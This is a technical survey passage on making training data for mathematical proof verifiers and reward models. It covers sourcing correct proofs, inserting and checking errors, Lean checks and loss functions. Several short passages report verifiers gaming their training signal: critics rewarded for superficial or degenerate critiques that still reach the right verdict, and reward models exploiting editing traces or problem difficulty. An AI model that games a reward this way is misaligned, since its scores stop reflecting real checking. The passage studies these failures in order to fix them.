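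The two tests are not directly comparable, since models in ProofBench can usually test code and correct it before they submit a proof. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored 46.5 and 17.8 in *AdvancedMathBench*, proved only 26% of the problems in ProofBench, so ProofBench is not simply an easier test. Most of the gap between that model and the leaders probably reflects real progress.

Newer models can also write long runs of correct proofs in ordinary language. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each proved all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* without error, according to an AI check that experts partly reviewed. These theorems are elementary and very well known, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar problems.

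Correct proofs from language models are still scarce on research-level problems. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) has 300 proof tasks from recent theoretical computer science papers. GPT-5.6-Pro solved 68% of them, and a system that combined several models solved 71%. Scientific American described a test of ten hard problems in which the best system solved six or seven. That system consulted several models when it got stuck, and some runs cost almost $1,000.

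*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt each at 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but spent $405, which was over the limit.

### Where positive samples come from

Reference solutions are the simplest source of correct long solutions. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 3,688 of them from published competition problems with little effort, but had too few incorrect solutions because published collections leave out failed attempts.

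Reference solutions also differ in style from model-written ones. If most correct training examples are polished human proofs and most incorrect ones are model-written, a verifier can learn to recognise the style and ignore the mathematics. New or unusual problems may also have no reference solution.

#### Sampling and selection

Sampling solutions from a model and keeping those with right answers produces positive examples with no work beyond running the model. This works only where there is an answer to check, and it also keeps solutions with the flawed reasoning described above. Kawabata and Sugawara tried to improve the method with a knockout tournament, in which the model that wrote the solutions compared those with right answers in pairs, and the overall winner became the positive example.

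With these positives, a verifier chose the sound solution to StrategyQA questions 39% of the time, up from 30%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it improved from 39% to 53%. The method needs no extra human labels, but too many rounds can strengthen the judging model's bias toward longer text. The winning solution may also be flawed, because sometimes no candidate is sound.

#### Rewriting and filling in steps

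A model can also start from a correct solution. Yang and colleagues had models rewrite reference proofs in their own words or fill in masked key steps. They also had models write proofs from the problem alone. The table shows the percentage of proofs by one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, that were correct on two competitions. It includes only proofs that passed the labelling process described below, so the percentages are not the model's overall success rates.

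| Task given to DeepSeek-R1 | Correct, Putnam Competition | Correct, USA Mathematical Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a reference proof | 742 of 912 (81%) | 130 of 208 (63%) |
| Write a proof from the problem alone | 369 of 563 (66%) | 46 of 171 (27%) |
| Fill in masked steps of a reference proof | 288 of 788 (37%) | 80 of 715 (11%) |

Rewriting was the best source of positive examples, but more than a third of the rewritten Olympiad proofs were wrong, even though the model was given a correct proof to rewrite. A paraphrase can break a proof by changing a single condition. Rewriting also adds new wording but no new arguments.

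Filling in masked steps produced fewer correct proofs than writing the whole proof from scratch. One likely reason is that the masked steps were the key ones, which tend to be the hardest. The model also had to fit its steps to someone else's argument, when it might have found a different approach easier. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting errors as subtle omissions and unjustified transitions that are hard to notice, so the method is more useful for producing negative examples than correct proofs.

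#### Labelling proofs with little human work

Each of these model-written proofs needs a label, and labelling them by hand is slow. In a related project, Yang and colleagues had two people label each of 864 proofs, with a third to settle disagreements, which took about 90 hours in total. Labelling their whole training set this way would have taken an estimated 1,200 hours or more.

The researchers used language models for most of this work. DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged it once each. The researchers discarded any proof on which the five judgments disagreed.

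People then checked samples from each "slice", Yang and colleagues' term for the proofs that one model wrote in one way for one source of problems, such as DeepSeek-R1's rewritten Putnam proofs. Proofs in the same slice tend to have similar errors, so people can tell from a small sample whether the automatic labels for that slice are reliable.

The checks had three rounds, which covered about 0.5%, 1% and 2.5% of the slice in total. To pass the three rounds, the automatic labels had to agree with the human ones at least 75%, 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. People checked at least 30 proofs in each slice. If a slice failed any round, the researchers discarded all of it.

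They audited 30 slices in less than 100 hours, and 18 passed. In those 18, the automatic labels matched people's judgments 94.3% of the time on average. Adding human-written proofs and some deliberately worthless ones, such as refusals, brought the final set to 20,904 examples.

At 94.3% agreement, about one label in 18 was wrong by the human standard. Requiring unanimous agreement also favours proofs that are easy to judge, so the set probably contains too few of the difficult cases where a verifier would be most useful. A flaw that all three models tend to miss would go undetected unless the human sample happened to include it.

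About two thirds of the final examples were positive, but this balance depends heavily on the source of the problems. Well-known competitions yield many positives because they come with correct solutions that models can copy and rephrase. Kong and colleagues worked with less familiar problems and found positives scarce.

#### Repairing flawed proofs

For their training data, Kong and colleagues chose proofs that an AI verifier judged inconsistently, because these would be the most informative for experts to annotate. Too many of the roughly 2,000 annotated proofs turned out to be wrong. To balance the data, the researchers gave the experts' suggested corrections to the models that had written the flawed proofs and asked for revisions. About 1,200 repaired proofs passed checks by strong models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and became positive samples.

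On the 94 test proofs, the verifier trained on the extra annotations alone had a true positive rate of 56.8%, so it rejected more than four in ten valid proofs. Adding the repaired proofs to the training data raised the true positive rate to 81.4%, while the true negative rate fell slightly, from 79.8% to 77.0%.

Repair takes a lot of expert work because someone has to find the flaw and explain how to fix it. The final check is also weak, since both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs among the 888. Some of the 1,200 positives may therefore still contain errors. Repaired proofs are useful for training because they resemble the flawed originals, so a verifier has to learn to tell them apart by the mathematics.

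#### Construction by a symbolic prover

A computer program can also build correct reasoning by applying rules of logic one at a time and translating each step into a sentence. If the program and the translation are sound, every step is valid, and producing more examples takes almost no extra effort. The main weakness is that the examples tend to be repetitive and limited to problems that a few formal rules can express. A verifier trained on them may not do well on the looser reasoning that models write for ordinary mathematics.

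#### Proofs checked in Lean

Lean can check a much wider range of mathematics. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used it to label proofs written in ordinary language. They had a Claude model write each step of a proof twice, once as a sentence and once as Lean code. The model did not receive Lean's output, so it could not use it to correct mistakes. If all the code passed and a second model confirmed that the sentences matched it, they labeled every step as a positive sample. Otherwise, they labeled the first failing step and all later steps as negative.

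About 17,800 theorem statements yielded 6,370 correct proofs and 4,264 incorrect ones without any human labels. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed a sample taken before the final filtering, without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

Lean makes it easier to confirm that a proof is right than that it is wrong, which is the reverse of the usual claim about certification. Code that passes has no gaps in its logic, but code can fail for reasons unrelated to the mathematics, such as applying an equation in the wrong direction. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the types of failure that mostly had such causes, but the reviewing model still classified 13 of 30 flagged steps in the two largest remaining types as sound.

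Lean checks only the formal version of a proof, and translating ordinary mathematics into Lean is difficult. *AIProver* (2026) tested this with several systems. When Claude Opus 5 worked as a coding agent, 88–94% of its translations compiled, depending on the test set, but only 33–57% both compiled and kept the original meaning. All of the strongest system's translations compiled, and 71–95% kept the meaning. If the meaning changes, Lean may verify a theorem other than the intended one. For this reason, Vals AI had experts write and review the formal statements in ProofBench.

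Translation can also cause sound proofs to fail. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and checks them. The system rarely passed a proof that experts considered wrong or incomplete, but of the 56 fully correct proofs, it reported an error in 11 and marked another 4 as incomplete. A developer who collected positive examples this way would lose more than a quarter of the correct proofs, and probably a larger share of those that are hard to express in Lean.

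## How is an error inserted into a correct solution, and how is it checked?

Inserting an error takes seven stages:

1. Take a correct trace.
2. Choose a step to alter.
3. Choose a type of error that the step allows.
4. Rewrite the step so that it contains the error.
5. Leave the later steps alone, or recompute them from the altered step.
6. Check that the altered step is wrong.
7. Record the position of the first error.

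To alter the counting solution, the editor put a miscount in step 3, recomputed the sum, checked the new count by multiplication, and recorded the error's position as 3.

The choice of step matters because a verifier can learn where errors tend to be. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) always puts the error in the first step, to train a model to reach the right answer from a flawed start. A verifier trained only on such samples could do well by marking every first step as wrong. Choosing the step at random avoids this. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) does so, and adds a correction after each inserted error.

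The choice of step limits the type of error that can be inserted. Steps 1 to 3 of the counting solution each state a count, so the obvious change is a wrong number. Step 4 combines the counts, which allows more kinds of error. An editor could miscalculate 33 + 20 − 6 as 49, or leave out the subtraction and get 53. A checker needs only arithmetic to catch the miscalculation, but must know that the first two counts both include the multiples of 15 to catch the missing subtraction.

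### Harmless edits

Changing a step does not always make it wrong. The table shows five edits to the counting solution.

| Edit | Altered text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change the count in step 3 | There are 7 multiples of 15. | Error at step 3 |
| Drop the subtraction in step 4 | 33 + 20 = 53 | Error at step 4 |
| Add brackets in step 4 | 33 + (20 − 6) = 47 | No error |
| Swap steps 2 and 3 | The multiples of 15 come before the multiples of 5. | No error |
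| Delete step 2 | The sum uses 20, which no earlier step provides. | Error at the sum, now step 3 |

The brackets look like a typical algebra mistake but leave the value unchanged. If the original line had been 33 − 6 + 20, putting brackets around the last two numbers would have changed its value from 47 to 33 − (6 + 20) = 7. A program that adds brackets will therefore produce some errors and some correct steps. If it labels every changed line as an error, some of its negative samples will train the verifier to reject correct steps.

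Deleting step 2 causes a different labelling problem. The next line, which counts the multiples of 15, is still correct, and the first error comes later, where the sum uses an unexplained 20. An editor who recorded the position of the deletion would mark the wrong line as the first error.

### Leaving or recomputing the later steps

In *StructReward*, Li and colleagues leave every step except the rewritten one unchanged. In the counting solution, step 4 would still subtract 6 and reach 47, so a verifier could find the error by noticing that two lines are inconsistent, without knowing anything about multiples. Natural errors create this inconsistency less often, because a solver who miscounts usually uses the wrong count in later steps.

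Recomputing the later steps removes the contradiction, but it often changes the final answer. The recomputed trace ends in 46, so a verifier that can solve the problem itself could reject the trace without checking the steps. A trace with unchanged later steps still ends in the right answer. Training on both kinds of trace would make the contradiction and the wrong final answer less reliable as clues.

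Li and colleagues used their altered traces to train models that solve problems containing images. The models learned to detect the error, locate it, and pick the correct version from a pair shown in random order. Automatic checks confirmed that exactly one step had changed materially and that a program could still parse the response. The checks did not test whether the new step was wrong, so harmless rewrites could enter the data labeled as errors.

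For a 4-billion-parameter model, removing the rewritten traces from training lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 63.0%. Li and colleagues reported only one result for each version, so part of this small difference may be due to chance.

### Fixed rules and prompted models

A program can alter a correct solution by following fixed rules, which takes little compute and produces an exact record of the change. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) describes this for proofs that Lean has already accepted. One rule replaces a theorem with a related one that does not fit the current goal. Another replaces one to three tactics (the commands that tell Lean how to prove something) with others that have a similar role. The program stores the original line, the new line and the line number.

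A substitute tactic will probably fail, but it may work, so someone has to run the altered proof to check. Fixed rules also tend to repeat the same few errors. If every wrong count were one too high, for example, a verifier might learn to look only for that.

A prompted language model can produce more varied errors that suit the particular problem, but its sentences may differ in style or length from the surrounding text. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) warns that reward models may exploit such superficial traces of editing.

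*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches to build Plan-RewardBench, which tests whether verifiers can choose the better of two records of an agent at work. About 70% of the records came from agents attempting tasks without interference. Another 8% contained errors inserted by fixed rules, such as dropping a budget limit, getting a sum wrong, or replacing a name with a similar one.

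A language model produced most of the remaining 22% by making small edits to records with high scores. It introduced one fault into each, such as having the agent follow a limit that the user had since changed. The model could change only the agent's messages to the user, not the recorded tool calls or their results, and had to keep the style similar.

Keeping the tool results fixed can give the error away, just as keeping the later steps of a solution can, because the new text may contradict them. Wang and colleagues discarded edits that introduced unintended contradictions, changed the user's request, or left differences in format or length that made the choice trivial.

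Another way to remove editing clues is to edit the correct samples too. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) pairs each faulty record of an agent's work with a matched control. In one type of pair, the faulty record ends with an added claim about an action the agent never took, and the control ends with an added claim that the record supports. Since both have an added sentence, the addition doesn't show which one is faulty. For the counting solution, an editor could pair the faulty step "7 multiples of 15" with a harmless rewording of the correct step.

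These controls also reveal false alarms. A verifier that flags every edited step would catch all the inserted errors but would wrongly reject the harmless controls.

### Wrong statements and missing steps

An inserted error can be a false statement or a gap. "There are 7 multiples of 15" is false on its own, so a verifier can reject it without reading the rest of the solution. If an editor instead deletes step 2, every remaining statement is still true, and the verifier has to detect that the sum uses a number the solution never derived. This is a different and possibly harder task.

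Deletions also leave clues. The trace becomes shorter, and its step numbers may skip from 1 to 3 if the editor doesn't renumber them. A small gap may not count as an error, since few people would object to a solution that gives the number of multiples of 5 only in the final sum.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* describes a way to create gaps without writing new text, by presenting a later step from the same trace as the next step. After step 1 of the counting solution, for example, the next step could be "33 + 20 − 6 = 47". The equation is correct, but two of its numbers have no support yet. The wording doesn't reveal the gap because the sentence comes from the original trace.

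This method assumes that a later step is always invalid if it comes early, which is false when the steps do not depend on each other. For example, the count of multiples of 15 does not use the count of multiples of 5, so it can follow step 1 directly, and labelling it an error would be wrong. To avoid such errors in labelling, someone would have to work out which earlier results each step uses.

### Building and checking errors with a logic program

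Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, use a symbolic prover, a program that works out what follows from given facts and rules. They work backwards from a conclusion, choosing rules and facts that would support it. The prover checks every step, so the resulting chain from the starting facts to the conclusion is valid.

They then corrupt one intermediate step. The rule used at that step determines which errors are possible. One rule in their examples states that exactly one of two statements is true:

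- London's childhood was near the coast.
- London (the name of a character) learned to navigate by sound.

Earlier steps in the chain show that the first statement is false, so the second must be true. In the corrupted step, the second statement is false instead, as if the rule required the two to match.

The prover adds the corrupted conclusion to the known facts and recomputes all later steps, so the trace is sound up to the error and consistent with the error afterwards. The prover then tests whether the corrupted conclusion still follows from the steps before it. If it does, the edit was harmless and Chi and Wang discard the sample.

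That test works for errors that make a conclusion false or unsupported. About 21% of the 20,000 training samples contain structural errors, such as using a rule backwards, arguing in a circle, or using a fact before establishing it. In these samples, the conclusion may be true, but the trace reaches it improperly. Chi and Wang therefore check that the step breaks a requirement on the direction of rules or the order of steps.

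In one example, a correct trace derives that a baker makes animal-shaped pastries, then uses this to show that baking brings him joy. The altered trace omits only the pastry step and still concludes that baking brings him joy, and all its conclusions also appear in the correct trace. The omitted fact follows from information already available, so the test for harmless edits would have rejected this sample.

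Chi and Wang also count a valid step as an error if it repeats something the trace has already established. These repetitions make up 5.9% of the samples. Repetition does not make an argument unsound, so a verifier trained on this data learns a stricter standard than logical correctness.

A language model then translates each pair of traces into English. Both versions use the same background story and the same sentences for each fact, so they differ mainly in their reasoning. The model's instructions forbid words such as "mistake", "invalid" and "assumes", which could reveal the label.

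#### How well the trained verifiers worked

Chi and Wang trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to judge each step as true or false. They labelled the corrupted step and all later ones as false. They used the models to choose among eight solutions to each problem in seven sets of logic problems, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step.

| Model used to choose among eight solutions | Average, Llama solutions | Average, Qwen solutions |
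|---|---|---|
| Same model without the training | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best comparison model with other training | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Model trained on inserted errors | 0.591 | 0.615 |

The training clearly improved selection over the untrained models, but the advantage over the best comparison model was small, especially for Qwen. Perfect selection would have scored about 0.8 or higher for both sets of solutions.

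A majority vote, which picks the most common answer and needs no verifier, scored 0.540 for Qwen. For Llama, Chi and Wang report an average of 0.574, but the seven scores they list average 0.609, which would be higher than the trained verifier's score. One of the seven is higher than the same table's score for perfect selection, which should be the maximum, so it may be a misprint. It is therefore unclear whether the Llama verifier did better than a vote.

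More data helped. With 5,000 training samples, the Llama verifier averaged 0.545 on the logic problems, compared with 0.591 with 20,000.

The improvement carried over only weakly to mathematics. On *ProcessBench*, the Llama model's average F1 score, which combines its accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, rose from 4.1 out of 100 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 samples and 19.2 with 20,000. That is still far too low for the verifier to be useful there. The choice of errors may partly explain this, since in 54% of the training samples the error is a mix-up of "and", "or" and "exactly one of", which is rarely what goes wrong in a calculation.

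#### Finding the first error

Chi and Wang also tested larger models on 100 of their own traces, each with seven to ten steps. Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of traces. On the same two measures, GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5%, and GPT-4o scored 47.9% and 16.0%.

Chi and Wang conclude that locating the first error is more than ordinary step classification, but much of the difference in accuracy could arise because locating an error takes several correct judgments in a row. To find an error at step 4, a model has to accept three sound steps and then reject the fourth. If its judgments were independent, Gemini 3.1 would do this 78% of the time (0.941^4) and GPT-5 56% of the time (0.866^4). Both figures are close to what the models achieved.

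*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* found a similar difference when models judged 300 formal logic proofs, half of them flawed. A theorem prover wrote 38 of the proofs, and the researchers inserted random errors into some of those. Language models wrote the rest, and any errors in those were the models' own. OpenAI's o3 gave the right yes-or-no verdict on 92% of the proofs, but its score fell to 82% when it also had to identify the first error in flawed proofs. GPT-4o's score fell from 51%, about chance level, to 23%.

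### Flawed proofs in Lean

Lean can check that an altered proof fails, which makes it useful for more advanced mathematics. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, used it to build 250 pairs of correct and incorrect proofs for testing reward models. The problems come from MiniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems written in Lean. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the incorrect versions using five strategies:

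- **Minimal change:** alter one name, operator or assumption in a correct proof.
- **Misleading comments:** take a failed proof by a specialised proving model and add comments that defend its reasoning.
- **Python code:** answer with a Python program where the task requires a Lean proof.
- **Typical mistakes:** write a new proof containing an error that language models often make.
- **Long proofs:** write an elaborate proof with many intermediate results, which turns out to be wrong.

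Only the minimal changes are inserted errors in the sense used here. The commented proofs contain natural errors. The instructions for long proofs asked for complexity but not for a mistake, so any errors in those proofs were Claude's own. Filtering kept the proofs that failed.

Ulusan and colleagues generated three candidates for each theorem and strategy. Except for the Python answers, each candidate had to be valid Lean code but fail Lean's check. Another filter removed trivial failures, such as an unexpected symbol, and kept those caused by a mismatch in the logic. For each strategy, they drew 50 pairs at random and inspected 10 of them by hand.

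A reward model succeeded on a pair only if it preferred the correct proof whichever proof came first. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table compares Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall, with CompassJudger-14B, a smaller model trained to compare responses.

| Strategy | Claude Opus 4.5 | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | 46% | 28% |
| Misleading comments | 52% | 34% |
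| Python code | 72% | 100% |
| Typical mistakes | 50% | 12% |
| Long proofs | 60% | 2% |

CompassJudger recognised every Python answer, a task that requires no mathematics, but almost never chose the correct proof over a long incorrect one. Its average across the five strategies would hide this difference. Claude wrote all the incorrect versions except the proofs underneath the misleading comments, so its scores may differ from those of a similarly able model judging another model's errors.

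#### When a failed proof is still good mathematics

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that Lean can reject code even when the argument behind it is sound. Ulusan and colleagues give one example of a minimal change to a proof that if a < b and b < c, then a < c. The altered version passes the two assumptions to Lean in the opposite order, and Lean rejects it, even though "b < c and a < b, so a < c" is valid reasoning in ordinary language.

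Their example of a long proof has a similar problem. It shows that n + 0 = 0 + n and that 0 + n = n, which together imply n + 0 = n. According to Ulusan and colleagues, the proof fails because its final command cannot combine the two results. Such proofs are fair negative samples for a verifier of Lean code, but translating them into English could produce correct arguments that are labeled incorrect.

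*ProofPatch* (2026), a tool for reviewing Lean theorems, alters a theorem's statement rather than its proof and separates several kinds of evidence that the change did damage. One example states that n − m + m = n for natural numbers n and m with m ≤ n. After the tool removes the condition m ≤ n, the old proof fails, and so do nine automatic proof methods.

Despite those failures, the new statement could still be true, with a proof that none of the methods found. Random testing then finds a counterexample, n = 0 and m = 1. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 0 − 1 is 0, and the left side comes to 1. The tool reports this only as a candidate counterexample because Lean's core checker has not confirmed it.

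Similarly, failing to prove an altered step in a solution gives a reason to suspect it, while a counterexample shows that it is false.

### Checks without a prover

Most written solutions have no formal version, so developers use less certain checks.

#### Comparison with the original

The easiest check is to compare the new step with the old one. A program can do this for many calculations by evaluating both versions. It would find that 33 + 20 − 6 and 33 + (20 − 6) both equal 47 and discard the edit.

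This works only if the original is correct and the two steps make claims that a program can compare. It does not help much when the new step uses a different method or leaves out a condition. It also misses an unsupported step that gives the same value, such as the final sum after an editor deletes step 2.

#### A second model

A second model can judge whether the altered step is wrong, given the original step and the location of the change. It should not be the model that made the edit, because that model may misunderstand the step in the same way again.

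Wang and colleagues used different models to write and judge their agent records. Each record received three scores from 1 to 5, and records whose scores differed by two or more points were reviewed again. The team dropped any that remained unclear. Finally, they compared the two records in each pair directly and kept the pair only if the result matched the label.

A second model can also have biases unrelated to the error. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first but only 9.8% of the time when it came second, because the model was choosing by position. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this bias.

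Even an unbiased checker selects for cases that are easy to judge, as happened with the automatic labels for model-written proofs. If a developer keeps only the errors that the second model recognises, the training data will contain few errors that this model misses.

#### Human review

People can settle cases that are difficult for models, but having them review every sample would remove much of the cost advantage of inserting errors. Developers therefore usually have people review only a small part of the data. Wang and colleagues had two people independently choose the better record in each of 291 pairs, and a third person settled disagreements.

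Agreement between the two reviewers, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.71 for complex planning tasks to 0.86 for tasks about refusing unsafe requests. This suggests that the reviewers interpreted the instructions in much the same way, but it does not directly measure how often the automatic labels matched their choices.

#### Continuing from the altered step

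A developer can also test an altered step by its effect on the final answer. A model completes the solution many times from the original step and many times from the altered one. If it reaches the right answer much less often from the altered step, the developer keeps that step as an error. This check needs only an answer key and a model that can solve the problem. Chen and colleagues use this kind of check on the altered steps that train their critic.

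The main problem is that a capable solver may notice the error and recover. A model that continues from "There are 7 multiples of 15" might work out that 7 × 15 is 105, correct the count to 6, and answer 47. If it did this nine times out of ten, its success rate would hardly fall, and the check would discard a real error. Training models to reach the right answer from a flawed start, as in *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, could make such recoveries more common.

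The check also discards errors that never affect the answer. The earlier argument that rounded 46.7 to 47 is one such error. Its reasoning is unjustified but its number is right, so a solver that continued from that step would usually give the correct answer.

The test can also flag a harmless edit as an error. Suppose an editor replaces the first step of the counting solution with a plan to go through all 100 integers one by one. The plan is valid, but a weak model is more likely to make a mistake following it. The model's success rate would fall, and the developer would label a valid step as an error.

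With few attempts, the developer can also mistake a sound step for an error by chance. If the solver succeeds half the time from a sound step, four independent attempts will all fail about 6% of the time (0.5^4). With eight attempts, this falls to about 0.4%. More attempts make the estimate more reliable, but they do not help detect real errors that the solver recovers from.

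## How do verifiers and reward models learn from these samples?

A developer with labelled traces still has to choose a training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. The objective determines which labels the samples need.

| Objective | Label needed | What the trained model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on whole solutions | Correct or incorrect, for each solution | A probability that the solution is correct |
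| Cross-entropy on steps | Correct or incorrect, for each step | A probability for every step |
| Pairwise loss | Which of two solutions is better | A score for ranking solutions |
| Reinforcement learning of a critique | Correct or incorrect, for each solution or step | A written critique that ends in a verdict |

Inserting an error into a correct trace can supply all of these labels, because the altered trace is incorrect, its first error is at a recorded step, and the original is the better of the two.

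### Scoring a solution or its steps

The standard loss described earlier is called the cross-entropy. An outcome reward model computes it once for each solution. A process reward model adds it up over the steps t, so its loss for a trace is

−Σ [c_t log p_t + (1 − c_t) log(1 − p_t)].

Suppose a process reward model gives the first three steps of the altered counting solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 of being correct. The two sound steps add 0.11 each to the loss and the miscount in step 3 adds 0.92, so training mainly lowers that step's score. An outcome reward model that gave the whole solution a probability of 0.6 would also have a loss of 0.92, but its label would not show which step was wrong. The model could learn that only from differences across many solutions.

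For the steps after the first error, Lightman and colleagues used no labels, while Chi and Wang labelled them all as false.

### Comparing two solutions

The pairwise loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If a reward model gives the correct solution a score of r⁺ and the incorrect one r⁻, the model takes the probability that the correct one is better to be σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss is

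−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻).

Suppose the correct counting solution scores 1.2 and the altered one scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap r⁺ − r⁻ has magnitude 1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻). This is 0.31 for the scores above, 0.69 if they are reversed, and 0.05 once the gap reaches 3. Crude errors teach the model little once it has learned to score them far below correct solutions, which happens early in training. This is one reason developers look for hard negatives.

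Only the difference between the two solutions' scores matters. When both solutions answer the same problem, anything that changes both scores equally, such as the problem's difficulty, cancels out, but signs of editing do not, because only one solution has them.

The loss also depends only on the difference between scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. This doesn't affect the ranking of solutions to one problem, but a developer who wants to accept or reject single solutions needs the scores to have a fixed overall level. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) add a small penalty on the square of each score, which keeps the scores near zero. In early experiments, they found that training progressed similarly with the pairwise loss and with cross-entropy.

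### Rewarding a written verdict

A critic writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and there is usually no model critique for it to copy. Reinforcement learning needs only the verdict's label. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, use the reward

R = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and −1 if it does not.

Training raises the average of R over many solutions. Shi and Jin trained their critic on competition problems, with labels from comparing final answers. Its accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and its critiques grew longer as it improved. They also used the AIME 2024 problems to pick the best version of the critic, so the 94.5% may be slightly high. On AIME 2025, a majority vote over many critiques was right about 96% of the time.

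The reward depends only on the verdict, so a critic can receive it despite bad reasoning. On balanced data, a critic that guesses is right half the time, and training reinforces whatever it wrote in those cases.

### Accepting or rejecting everything

Training a verifier on equal numbers of positive and negative samples removes the benefit of always giving the more common label, but the verifier may still favor one label on new material. Chen and colleagues tested several models on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps from PRM800K and DeltaBench, a collection of long traces written by reasoning models.

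| Model | Test set | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted to act as a critic | PRM800K | 18.6% | 85.2% | 51.9% |
| Math-Shepherd, a process reward model | DeltaBench | 7.7% | 98.8% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | DeltaBench | 90.1% | 26.8% | 58.5% |

The three averages are close, but two of the models reject nearly everything and the third accepts nearly everything. The Qwen model was well balanced on PRM800K, where it accepted 74.4% of correct steps and rejected 72.8% of incorrect ones, but it was not well balanced on longer traces.

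### ProofVerifier

A verifier can also start out biased toward accepting, and training can increase that bias. Yang and colleagues had this problem with ProofVerifier, which they trained on the 20,904 labelled proofs described earlier. They started from open models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and rewarded each critique whose verdict matched the label.

At first, the models accepted most proofs. Their acceptances were short, while a rejection took longer because it had to find the flaw. This made the weighting of long and short critiques important. Suppose a model writes two critiques of a proof, one of 100 tokens and one of 900:

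- **Equal weight per critique** gives each one half of the total, so a token in the short critique counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. In training, this strengthened short, superficial acceptances until the verifier wrote almost no reasoning, even though its reward still looked healthy.
- **Equal weight per token** gives the long critique 90% of the total. The verifier's critiques then became longer and more repetitive.

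Yang and colleagues combined the two schemes, weighting the first at 60% and the second at 40%. In this example, the short critique would get 34% of the weight and the long one 66%. The mixture kept critique length stable for all three models.

The other problem was that some critiques repeated phrases or broke off mid-thought, yet earned a reward because they ended in the right verdict. Rewarding these critiques made them more common, and the model often degenerated within another five to ten training steps. Yang and colleagues had a second model, DeepSeek-V3.1, check every critique for such flaws without judging the mathematics, and withheld the reward from any it flagged. This added about 20% to the training time and about $200 to the cost.

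The second model flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of critiques during one stretch of training. Yang and colleagues put its true positive and true negative rates at about 96% each. Those rates cannot apply to the same critiques, because a model that wrongly flagged 4% of the normal ones would flag more than 2% overall. The 96% may come from a sample with a larger share of abnormal critiques.

With these two changes, training ran for more than 300 steps without collapsing. The table shows accuracy on 238 proofs that people labelled for the project and on 292 human-labelled proofs from the Open Proof Corpus (OPC).

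| Size of model | Project's test, before | Project's test, after | OPC, before | OPC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 71.6% | 76.8% | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 79.0% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| 32 billion | 72.5% | 82.4% | 70.2% | 81.3% |

The untrained models were about equally accurate at every size, but the largest gained the most from training. After training, it also scored higher on the project's test than GPT-5-mini (74.6%) and Gemini-2.5-Flash (74.5%), both of which had helped label its training data.

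In the project's test, 141 of the 238 proofs are correct, so accepting every proof would give an accuracy of 59%. Yang and colleagues break down the smallest model's results on the incorrect proofs by type of error. Combined, these results show that the model accepted about 43% of the incorrect proofs after training, down from 56%. Its overall accuracy implies that it accepted about 90% of the correct proofs both before and after, so all of the improvement came from rejecting more incorrect proofs.

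The variety of the training proofs mattered a lot. When Yang and colleagues removed the variety in how models had produced the proofs, which left about a third of the data, the smallest model's accuracy after training was 69.9%, lower than with no training. OPC-R1-8B, another verifier trained from the same base model on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs from OPC, scored 82.0% on OPC but only 64.6% on the project's test. Each verifier did best on the test that resembled its training data.

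### Learning the wrong difference

A verifier can use any feature that correlates with the label, even one that doesn't determine whether a solution is correct, such as the problem's difficulty. Shi and Jin had a model write 16 solutions to each problem. For some easy problems all 16 were correct, and for some hard ones all were wrong. A verifier could label these solutions by judging how hard the problem looked, without reading them, so Shi and Jin dropped both groups of problems. In a comparison run that kept them, the verifier was less accurate, and the difference grew as training went on.

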